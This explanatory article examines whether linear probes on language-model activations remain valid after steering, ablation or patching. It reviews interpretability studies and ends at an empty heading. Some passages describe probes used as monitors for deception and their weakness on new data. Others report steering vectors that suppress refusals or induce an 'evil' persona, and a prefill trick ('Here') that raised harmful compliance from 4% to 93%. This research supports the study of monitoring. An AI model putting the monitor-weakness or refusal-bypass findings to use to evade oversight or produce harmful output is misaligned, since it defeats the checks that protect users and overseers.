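# Can readout probes be trusted on activations pushed off their training distribution?

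## What is a readout probe, and why use one on an altered activation?

A readout probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used probes to find out what information networks carry, such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a chatbot's answer is deceptive. Other techniques alter activations in the middle of a run, either to test what they do or to change the network's behaviour. Researchers often combine the two by applying a probe to activations they have just altered. The probe will always return an answer, but whether that answer still measures anything depends on how the probe was built and what the alteration did.

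### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation, written h, and the pair of layer and position is its site. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

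new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

where attention carries information between token positions and the MLP, a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Unroll this over many layers and an activation turns out to be the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

That running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever enters the sum stays there until a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this cancelling. Addition also makes intervention easy, because a researcher can add a vector to the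 sum just as a layer does, and every later layer will take the result as its input.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe has a weight vector w, with one weight per entry of h, and a number b. Its score is w·h + b, where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and true statements average (4, 3) while false ones average (1, −1). The simplest way to get w is to subtract the false mean from the true mean, which gives (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so the unit direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). The point halfway between the means, (2.5, 1), has w·h = 2.3, so setting b = −2.3 puts the boundary between "true" and "false" there. A new activation h = (2, −1) then scores 0.4 − 2.3 = −1.9, and σ(−1.9) is about 0.13, so the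 probe classifies the statement as false.

This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed under the name "mass-mean" in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of simple true and false statements. Its direction needs no training, but its probabilities may not match how often the probe is right, because the method does not adjust the length of w to make them match. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes a partial remedy, which keeps the direction and fits b by logistic regression.

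Logistic regression can also find w itself. It labels each training example y = +1 or −1 and chooses w and b to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))). Most researchers add a penalty on the size of w, and *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why they need one. With thousands of dimensions and few labelled examples, a flat boundary can often separate the two classes perfectly or nearly so. When the separation is perfect, scaling w up keeps lowering the loss, so no finite solution exists without the penalty. The strength of the penalty, which the researcher chooses, also partly determines how extreme the probe's probabilities are.

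The two methods can find different directions even when both classify well. Marks and Tegmark argue this with a two-dimensional example. Let truth be t = +1 or −1, entering the activation along (1, 0), and let an unrelated feature f, which varies a lot, enter along (1, 1). Every activation is then (t + f, f). The difference of class means recovers (1, 0), the direction along which truth enters, but its score is t + f, so it also varies with f. Logistic regression finds a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels f and gives a score proportional to t. This direction reads truth more accurately, but it differs from the one along which truth enters the activation. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix makes much the same correction.

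Real activations show the same divergence. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), probes predicted how Llama-3.1-8B would resolve conflicting instructions. The difference-of-means probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and the covariance-corrected version 0.97, each at its own best layer. The three directions were geometrically distinct.

It is a little surprising that a linear probe works on a deep nonlinear network. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces this, because attention and the final output step read the residual stream through linear maps. A feature read this way must then occupy the same linear subspace in every context that expresses it. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output step in place of the linear one. The network reached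 about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe succeeded only in the training runs where the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle. Linear readability therefore seems to depend partly on linear outputs. But the theorem covers only activations produced by sequences of real tokens, so it guarantees nothing for vectors that no such sequence produces.

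### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h becomes h + αv

If we steer the earlier activation (2, −1) with the probe's own direction as v and α = 5, we get (2, −1) + (3, 4) = (5, 3). The two class means in the example are 5 apart, so this push is one class gap. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) follow Marks and Tegmark in calibrating steering in this unit, and try strengths of up to two class gaps in either direction.

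Ablation removes something. To remove a unit direction w, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h becomes h − (h·w)w

Here h·w = 0.4, so the part to subtract is (0.24, 0.32) and the result is (1.76, −1.32), which has no component along w. A common variant adds back a typical value instead of leaving the component at zero. If the average of h·w over the data is 2.3, adding 2.3w gives (3.14, 0.52). The choice matters because false statements in this example average −0.2 along w, so ablating to zero makes every statement look rather false.

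Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the network. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations from that run into the Chicago run, one site at a time, recording how far each copy moved the output from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of sites had an effect: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the last position, where the model gives its answer. They interpreted the second group as representing whether the statement is true and fitted their probes there.

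That procedure swaps whole activations. If the other run's activation is h′ = (4, 2), then (2, −1) simply becomes (4, 2). Researchers can also patch along one direction only:

h becomes h + ((h′ − h)·w)w

With h′·w = 4 and h·w = 0.4, the change is 3.6w = (2.16, 2.88) and the result is (4.16, 1.88). This activation matches the second run along w and the first run in all directions perpendicular to w, but neither run produced it. The same can happen with the other two operations. Natural activations are those that real inputs produce without interference. An altered activation may land off-distribution, where natural activations are rare or absent.

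### Why researchers probe altered activations

One reason to use a probe on an altered activation is to check that the intervention did what its designer intended. Gao and colleagues describe "probe-then-steer" pipelines, in which the probe's normalised weight vector becomes the steering vector. They use a rule from earlier work to choose the smallest steering strength, α, that brings the probe's probability on the altered activation up to a target. If the activation already meets the target, the rule adds nothing. Because such a pipeline uses the same probe to set the steering strength and to check the result, the check will almost always pass.

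Probes also help trace an effect through later layers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how happy, sad or angry a model would rate a story after each sentence, then steered along the probes' weights. Steering at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. To find out why, they read probes at a series of layers. The happiness score rose at the steered layer and faded within a few more. When they steered eight consecutive layers, the rise lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance. This is probably right, since the model's behaviour did not change either. The fading score alone would not be enough to show it, because the effect could persist in a form that later probes, trained on unsteered stories, don't detect.

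Monitoring is the most important practical use of probes, which take very little compute to run. According to Bajwa and Poesio, a probe that McKenzie and colleagues built in 2025 to flag high-stakes conversations rivalled fine-tuned language-model monitors with up to a million times less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs meant for a deployed system, the simplest of which averages a linear score over all tokens. Neither probing nor steering requires retraining the model, so it is natural to want both on the same one. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface in which a user can score each token of a conversation for deception or sycophancy and generate steered replies from the same menu of directions. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a small Llama model continues Conrad's novella while being steered towards calm or storm,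 and a probe selects among candidate continuations and measures how closely the text follows the intended arc.

If such a monitor reads from the steered run itself, its probe receives altered activations. The monitor can instead run the finished text through an unaltered copy of the model, which gives the probe natural activations, though the text may be rather odd.

### What the probe's accuracy covers

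Researchers measure a probe's accuracy by training it on some natural activations and testing it on others. That accuracy may not hold for activations changed by steering, ablation or patching, because they come from a different distribution.

A probe's accuracy can fall sharply even without an intervention, when only the text changes. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe for deception, averaged over tokens, had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). On two new sets of deceptive and honest dialogues, it scored 0.722. All five of their probes for high-stakes situations lost between 0.20 and 0.28 when they moved from synthetic prompts to real conversations. An intervention adds a different kind of shift, which a test set of natural examples cannot measure,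 however varied it is.

Much of the confusion about probes and interventions comes from mixing up three questions: whether a property can be read from the activations, whether the network uses it, and whether a probe's reading is valid after an intervention. Ordinary probe accuracy measures only the first. A high score on fresh natural data shows that the activations carry information about the property or something correlated with it.

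A model may not use the information a probe reads from its activations, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports predicting from a model's internal states whether an upcoming answer would be correct, then steering along the kind of directions used for this prediction. Stronger steering had larger effects, and these reached the model's output, but success on held-out questions did not consistently improve. The evaluations were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

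Marks and Tegmark found that probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions change a model's output. They steered LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements along each direction and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones). With training data about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements with very similar accuracy. A difference-of-means direction trained to tell probable text from improbable text scored 0.70, even though it was an unreliable truth detector. Its score may have been high because probability and truth were strongly correlated in the test statements.

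A probe can do well on both counts and still give a worthless reading on an altered activation. The reading is valid only if the relation between score and property that held on natural activations also holds on altered ones. This is hard to check, partly because the right answer is unclear. On natural activations the label comes from the input, so "Chicago is in Canada" is labelled false. The statement is still false after the activation is steered towards truth, but the researcher presumably wants to know something else, such as whether the network now treats the statement as true.

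Different ways of checking whether steering worked can conflict. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, by one class gap along the difference of means. On unfamiliar maths questions, the model's own yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was sycophantic moved nearly a full class gap in the wrong direction. But a separate language model rated the sycophancy of the steered model's replies at 9.42 out of 10, up from about 1, so a probe reading taken during that run could not have agreed with both measures.

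## How far do steering, ablation and patching move activations from natural ones?

How unusual a steered activation is depends on the direction of the added vector as well as its length. Steering a "false" activation by the full gap between the classes can place it among the "true" ones, where natural activations are common. A much smaller push in a direction along which natural activations hardly vary can place it where none occur. Researchers therefore compare the altered activation with a sample of natural ones, and the result depends heavily on the method of comparison.

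### Ways to measure displacement

The simplest measure is the distance from the altered activation to its nearest neighbour in the natural sample. This assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but with thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand samples, even a fresh natural activation usually lies far from its nearest neighbour. The measure therefore needs a baseline, which is the distance from held-out natural activations to their nearest neighbours in the sample. The measure also misses collapse, because all the distances would be zero if an intervention sent every activation to the same point in the natural sample.

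Nearest-neighbour distance normally uses Euclidean length, which treats all directions alike. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this can hide large errors in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. In one vision model, a single direction held 96% of the variance in the activations. The autoencoder's error was 1.3% of the total with that direction included and 34% without it. An intervention could likewise scramble every direction except the dominant one and still look small in Euclidean distance.

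Mahalanobis distance corrects for uneven spread:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Starting from the mean, a push of 5 along the first axis gives D = 0.5, and the same push along the second gives D = 5. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this distance to choose the largest steering strength that keeps an activation within the target class. They first reduce the activations to the directions of greatest variance by principal component analysis (PCA), because covariance estimates in very many dimensions need too many samples. The price is a blind spot, since any displacement perpendicular to the retained directions disappears before they measure it.

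How many activations count as out of distribution also depends on the cut-off. Vogels and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of natural distances. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations with D above 2 by default. For normally distributed data in k dimensions, D² averages k, so a typical natural activation in a hundred dimensions has a D of about 10. A threshold of 2 would flag practically all natural activations in that case, compared with about 5% in one dimension and 14% in two.

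By the same arithmetic, mean ablation gets a perfect score of D = 0 because it replaces an activation with the mean, yet in a hundred dimensions hardly any natural activation comes near the mean. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they ablated with the average of 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. They do not regard this average as an encoding of medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre".

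A single mean and covariance also describe curved data badly. If natural activations form a ring, the empty centre again has D = 0. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a local alternative. It fits a plane to the nearest neighbours of a natural activation, capturing at least 95% of their variation, and measures how far the altered activation is from that plane. This follows curves, but the plane extends beyond the data. If natural activations occupy a line segment from 0 to 10, a point at 50 on the same line has a distance of zero. The measure can therefore miss shifts caused by steering, which often pushes along a direction in which natural activations already vary.

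Earth mover's distance compares whole distributions. It is the smallest average distance that the activations in one sample would have to move to match the other sample. Averaging hides rare but large displacements. Moving one activation in a hundred by 10 units adds about as much to the distance as moving all of them by 0.1. The measure also ignores which activation went where. If an intervention swapped the positions of the activations for true and false statements, the two samples could have a distance of zero even though every probe reading would be wrong about the input.

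### Why patching leaves the natural region

Patching a whole activation doesn't move the site away from natural activations, since the replacement is itself natural. Its combination with the activations at other positions may be unnatural, but measuring any of these distances at one site won't reveal that. But Grant and colleagues prove that patching only some of an activation's entries can move it outside the natural region, for almost any shape that region might have.

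Their simplest case has two dimensions. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take a source activation c + u and a target activation c + v, both in the disc. The patch keeps the first coordinate of the source and the second of the target:

patched activation = c + (u₁, v₂)

The patched activation's squared distance from the centre is u₁² + v₂², so it lies outside the disc whenever that sum exceeds r². For example, if the source is the rightmost point of the disc, u = (r, 0), and the target is the topmost, v = (0, r), the patched activation is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is r√2, about 41% greater than the disc's radius.

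This is the worst case. In this toy example, if the source and target are drawn independently and uniformly from the disc, the patch lands outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9%.

A region contains the result of every possible coordinate patch between its points only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural activation and patching in one coordinate at a time, taking each value from a natural activation that has it. If no patch leaves the region, the finished combination must lie in it too. Among convex regions (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

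The argument only works if natural activations lie in a region with a boundary. A normal distribution has some density everywhere, so no patch can leave it, though a patch may land where the density is very low. The theorem also doesn't establish how often or how far patched activations leave the region in a real network, so both have to be measured.

### Measurements in trained networks

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by three techniques. They tested mean-difference patching, which amounts to steering by the difference between two class means, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The task examined how the model links entities to their attributes, and they used 100 contexts and four token positions. They also compared 2,000 sparse autoencoder reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural activations. Finally, they tested distributed alignment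 search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which subspace to patch so that behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. For DAS, they compared 1,000 patched activations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model with natural ones.

In all three cases, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations exceeded the distance between two sets of natural activations. The paper plots these distances but doesn't give their values, so the techniques can't be compared precisely. For mean-difference patching, the scatter plot of natural and altered activations comes from layer 10, where displacement was smallest. Grant and colleagues stress that displacement alone does not invalidate the methods, because it can be harmless or pernicious depending on what the network does with it and what the researcher claims.

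They do give figures for a small artificial task. Each simulated activation had 18 entries, two of which determined which of ten classes it belonged to, and a small network learned to identify the class. When they trained DAS only to produce the right behaviour, the earth mover's distance along the two informative dimensions was 0.032. The distance fell to 0.007 when they instead trained it to bring each patched activation close to the average natural activation with the intended values. The interventions produced the predicted class 99.7% and 99.9% of the time respectively, so their success rates gave almost no indication of the more than fourfold difference in displacement.

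Larger displacement did go with lower accuracy when the learned subspaces were transferred to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, a straight line explained 73% of the variation. However, the residuals were heavily skewed, so a few unusual runs may account for much of the fit.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the network's response changed most steeply. The results were almost identical whether the target was a natural activation or its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, apart from a small systematic shift. Reconstructions also had plateaus around them, as natural activations do, where small changes had little effect. This is compatible with the displacement that Grant and colleagues found for sparse autoencoders, because they measured geometry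 in one model and the GPT-2 experiment measured the response of another. An activation can be measurably displaced and still affect later layers much as the original would.

Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched, ablated and swapped activations in Gemma 3 27B to find where the model stores its confidence in an answer. They report that the resulting shifts stayed within the natural variation between pairs of trials. This is expected for patching and swapping, which insert whole activations from other runs. The comparison is also lenient, because a shift within this range can still take an activation outside the natural distribution. If natural activations filled a disc of radius r, two of them could be up to 2r apart, but a shift slightly longer than r would move an activation from the centre to outside the disc. A shift of ordinary size may also be in a direction in which natural activations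 rarely vary.

Their better evidence is that interventions at the line break after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, while interventions that shifted activations by a comparable amount at the next token did not. This counts against the view that any disturbance of that size would have produced the effect.

Even moderate steering can produce unnatural activations when the natural ones form a curved set. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's activations represent normal distributions over numbers, and the activations for different means lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 made the model's predictions much too spread out by the time they were centred on 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread about right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*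 (2026) also obtained more natural outputs by steering along a fitted surface.

### Can a prompt reproduce a steered activation?

All of these comparisons use a finite sample, so they can't rule out that some untested prompt would produce the altered activation. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly.

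The proof treats the network's weights as random. For each pair of prompts, let g be the squared distance between the steered activation of the first and the natural activation of the second. g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is positive, which Mishra and colleagues construct case by case. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many events of probability zero have a total probability of zero, so the probability that any pair matches is zero.

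The first theorem establishes this for a random steering vector, and the second does so for the difference of means, the kind of steering vector most researchers use. A third theorem covers a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one position. The match almost surely fails at the next position.

All but one of the theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The MLP layers must use a smooth function such as GELU or tanh, and the weights must start from a continuous random distribution and undergo finitely many steps of gradient descent. For the difference of means, the two sets of example prompts must vary in length and in their tokens. The exception is that the proof requires exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover quantisation, the storage of numbers at low precision, though their experiments gave similar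 results on a model quantised to 4 bits.

Those experiments used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer and two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona. For each vector, they tested ten prompts with a search algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt.

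When the search accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. One explanation is that steering moves activations roughly at right angles to the differences between tokens. Even a large push in such a direction would leave an activation closer to its original token's activation than to any other token's. Because the search keeps the prompt's length fixed, another experiment added up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. In the Llama model, the added examples eventually overcame refusals, but the activations moved further from the steered ones.

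An activation that no prompt can produce may still get nearly the same probe score as a natural one, so the theorem does not imply that probes are untrustworthy on every steered activation. Prompts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary produce finitely many activations, and even without the length limit there would be only countably many. Because activation space is continuous, if we add a random vector of length one billionth to a natural activation, almost surely no prompt will reproduce the result. But a linear probe's score changes by at most one billionth of the length of its weight vector w.

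Probes don't need an exact match either. A new natural activation almost surely differs from every activation in the probe's training set, and probes often classify such examples well. The important question is how far an activation can move from natural ones before the probe's score loses its meaning. The theorem applies equally to small and large shifts, so it has no bearing on distance or probe error. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

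Their narrower and better-supported conclusion about safety testing is that steering a model into harmful behaviour does not prove that a prompt could put it in the same internal state. Other methods may still produce similar behaviour. When they forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its reply with "Here", its compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% they obtained by steering.

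### Output quality as an indirect measure

Strong steering often produces incoherent text, and a natural guess is that the activations have moved too far for later layers to process. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this guess into a mathematical model. They call the ability of later layers to handle an activation its validity, and assume that validity never increases with distance from a low-dimensional set of typical activations. For a positive steering strength m (α in the earlier notation), average validity is

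D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

Here D is a validity between 0 and 1, not the Mahalanobis distance. The parameter m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation is supposed to meet the typical set, L₊ sets how quickly validity falls, and p₊ shapes the tail. Negative strengths have their own three parameters. With m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, validity is 1 without steering, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4.

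One steering study measured the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave to pairs of prepared answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's "preference", and their sum gives its "utility", a proxy for coherent and relevant output. As steering grew stronger, preference first changed almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility generally peaked near zero steering strength and declined in both directions. These observations are solid, but utility could also fall because the model had switched to a different, equally coherent wording.

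The model fits the observed curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). But Xu and colleagues never measured the distance from an activation to the typical set. They inferred m₊ and L₊ from the same curves the model is meant to explain. The model has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero, plus a scale and an offset, so it could fit many smooth, hump-shaped curves, whatever caused them.

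Predicting new examples with curves fitted on training examples is a harder test. For steering vectors, the preference curves had an R² between 0.65 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases and −0.14 in the other. A negative R² means that predicting the average would have been more accurate. Predictions were much worse for some direct changes to the weights, with an R² as low as −12. The decline with strength is therefore fairly regular for steering, though its exact shape is less regular.

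Utility sometimes rose under slight steering. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the typical set, and they allow for this in their formula by letting m₊ differ from zero. This makes the geometric explanation harder to refute. A direct test would measure the distance to natural activations at each steering strength and check whether utility falls as that distance grows.

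## If steering raises a probe's score, has anything been measured?

When a researcher uses a linear probe to check steering at the steered site, we can calculate the change in its score without running the network:

new score = w·(h + αv) + b = old score + α(w·v)

The change doesn't depend on h, so every input's score shifts by the same amount. If w·v = 0.6 and α = 8, the score rises by 4.8. An activation that starts on the boundary between the classes, with a score of 0, goes from a probability of 0.50 to 0.99. The same rise would occur even if every later layer had random weights or didn't use the property.

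The rise is still a useful check on the code. If a researcher expects a rise of 4.8 and finds 2.4 or −4.8, the program has probably halved the steering strength or reversed its sign. Scores are better than probabilities for this check because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. For example, raising a score by 4.8, from −10 to −5.2, raises the probability only from 0.00005 to 0.005.

The most common steering vectors guarantee a rise in a linear probe's score. If v is the probe's own weight vector, w·v is the squared length of w, which is always positive. If v is the difference between two class means, w·v is the gap between the classes' average scores. Adding this difference once to the activations of false statements therefore gives them, on average, exactly the same score as true ones. A random vector of the same length barely moves the score because, in thousands of dimensions, it is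 almost perpendicular to w, so this control's result at the steered site also follows from arithmetic alone. For a nonlinear probe, the change in score is no longer αw·v, but the new score still depends only on h + αv and the probe.

### Reading at a later layer

A reading at a later layer can say something about the network, because the layers in between have processed the change. But it also includes some of the same arithmetic, because αv stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. For a probe with weights w′ at a later layer and the same token position,

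change in score = α(w′·v) + w′·r

where r is the total change in what the intervening layers add. Suppose α = 8, w′·v = 0.4 and the score rises by 2. Addition alone accounts for 3.2, so the intervening layers contributed −1.2. The score went up even though the network worked against the steering.

Applying the probe at an unsteered token position removes the first term, since any change there must have arrived through attention. The change then comes from the network, though the probe could still give a wrong score if the activation is far from its training data.

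### Two studies that used probe scores as the outcome

Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational questions into six levels, from Remember (level 0) to Create (level 5). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) fitted probes that identified a question's level from a language model's activations with about 90% accuracy. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 73%. To test whether the model uses this information, they steered one model at several layers between 5 and 20. Their steering vector was the average activation for Create questions minus the average for questions at the original level. The probe's predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5 on average, and stronger steering raised it further.

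At the steered layer, a strength of α = 1 moves the average activation of the original level onto the Create average. If the shifted activations are spread around that point much as real Create activations are, the probe should classify most of them as Create. The predicted level would then rise by nearly 5 for Remember questions, 4 for Understand questions and so on down to 1, or about 3 on average. The observed rise was half of this or less. Perhaps the probe was applied at a later layer, where the effect had weakened, or perhaps the average includes weaker steering. The paper does not give the layer where the probe was applied, so we can't tell how much the network contributed to the result. It also reports no control direction.

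Raimondi and Gabbrielli call the shift in the probe's prediction necessary but not sufficient for showing a causal role. They knew of no reliable classifier for the Bloom level of generated text, so they compared examples by eye. After moderate steering at layer 5, the probe's score rose and the model's question became more analytical, moving from the differences between two kinds of graph to how to interpret the data. The score also rose with steering at layer 20, but the text was incoherent: "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation".

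In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) gave computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. They fitted a linear probe at layer 12 to predict each object's three coordinates. They then constructed a steering vector so that adding α times the vector to the activation raises the predicted x-coordinate by exactly α and leaves the other two unchanged. As a control, they chose a vector of the same length that changes none of the predictions. They tested both vectors on 15 objects, three in each of five scenes.

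| Strength α | Shift from arithmetic alone | Observed shift with steering vector | Observed shift with control vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.102 | +0.020 |
| −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.056 | +0.005 |
| +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.071 | +0.009 |
| +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.091 | +0.001 |

The probe's prediction moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials with the steering vector and in 29 of 60 with the control. Wang and Gao conclude that the model relies on this direction for its internal representation of position. But a vector designed to move the probe's prediction will do so more reliably than one designed not to, even if the model uses neither. The experiment measured only the probe's predictions, not the model's answers to spatial questions. Wang and Gao also report that the steering vector's effect was about 82 times the control's, but that ratio comes from α = +0.30, where the control's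 shift happened to be almost zero. At α = −0.30 the ratio was 4.9.

The observed shifts are only 30% to 47% of α. A reading at the steered site would have given exactly α every time, with no trials in the wrong direction. Wang and Gao do not explain the shortfall. One possibility is that they added the vector to the input of layer 12 but read the probe from its output. In that case the addition would still contribute α, so at α = +0.30 the layer itself would have contributed about −0.21, and the network's only effect on the result would have been to oppose the steering.

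The formula also holds for a probe that has learned nothing. In a separate test at layer 17, a similar probe did slightly worse than a constant guess at predicting the x-coordinate.

### How later layers respond to a push

Later layers often shrink a disturbance. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) shows this in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a noisy draft over many steps. It used probes to estimate from the activations how far the refinement had progressed. After steering at layer 6 towards a false value, the probe readings drifted back layer by layer until they almost matched the unsteered readings in the final blocks. Steering towards extreme values left a gap that lasted into the deeper layers.

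In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in which activation space is a set of basins, regions where later layers draw nearby activations together. To look for basins, they drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin so that every point had the same length. They passed the points through a few layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. Neighbours stayed relatively close around natural activations, but between two natural activations there was usually a ridge where the layers pushed neighbours apart. Pairs of synthetic activations tended to share one basin with no ridge between them, even when they came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Ridge height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with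 an AUROC of at least 0.938 in every model.

If this picture is right, a weak push would leave the activation in its original basin, and the effect of the push would fade. A push strong enough to cross the ridge would move the activation into another basin, where later layers would preserve the change. The score of a probe at a later layer could therefore jump at some steering strength, whereas the score of a probe at the steered site rises linearly with strength.

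Finlayson and colleagues also tested this idea on behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless question. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text, 77.9% of the resulting tokens were Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the basins help predict what the model will write.

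The evidence that layers correct errors is less direct. Natural activations usually grow a little longer at each layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. Over more layers, the synthetic activations' growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations had moved to a more natural region. This is plausible, but an activation can return to a natural region without returning to where it would have been. A later probe would then be reading a fairly ordinary activation whose content had changed.

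Self-repair is a closely related effect. If a researcher ablates one attention head, for example, later heads may change their output and make up part of the loss. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which studies whether a model can detect that someone has steered it, reports that ablating the five most important heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper calls this consistent with self-repair, but redundancy would produce the same result. If many heads carry the same signal, losing five makes little difference even if the others don't react. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the remaining heads changed their output after the ablation.

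### Has a fading effect vanished?

When a probe's score returns to normal at later layers, the effect of steering may have vanished, or the network may have re-encoded it in a form the probe cannot detect. Suppose steering shifts a later activation by (0, 3) and the probe there has weights (1, 0). The score does not change, even though the activation is still 3 units from its unsteered value. The effect may also have spread to other token positions through attention before it faded at the steered one.

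*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives good evidence of re-encoding. The study trained a separate vector at each layer to improve a model's reasoning, then followed the shift that an early vector produced in later layers. In the next layer, the shift had almost the same direction for every input, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarity then declined, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end of the network. The shift therefore kept a common direction across inputs, but that direction was nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at the later layers, so measuring along those vectors would have detected almost none of it.

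*Steering Awareness* describes another change of form, in which the disturbances for 18 concepts turned steadily towards the "detection direction" between layers 28 and 41. None of these concepts had been used to find that direction. A probe's score for one of them might fall over these layers, even as the network's signal that something has disturbed it grows.

Behaviour helps to decide between the explanations. Steering had little effect at early layers in the diffusion models, or on the stories that Bigelow and colleagues steered at a single layer, which fits with the probe readings returning to normal. If behaviour does change while the score fades, the effect must have survived somewhere the probe does not read. The length of the difference between the steered and unsteered activations also helps. If it shrinks along with the score, the disturbance has probably gone from that site, but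 if only the score shrinks, re-encoding is more likely.

### When the probe moves more than the behaviour

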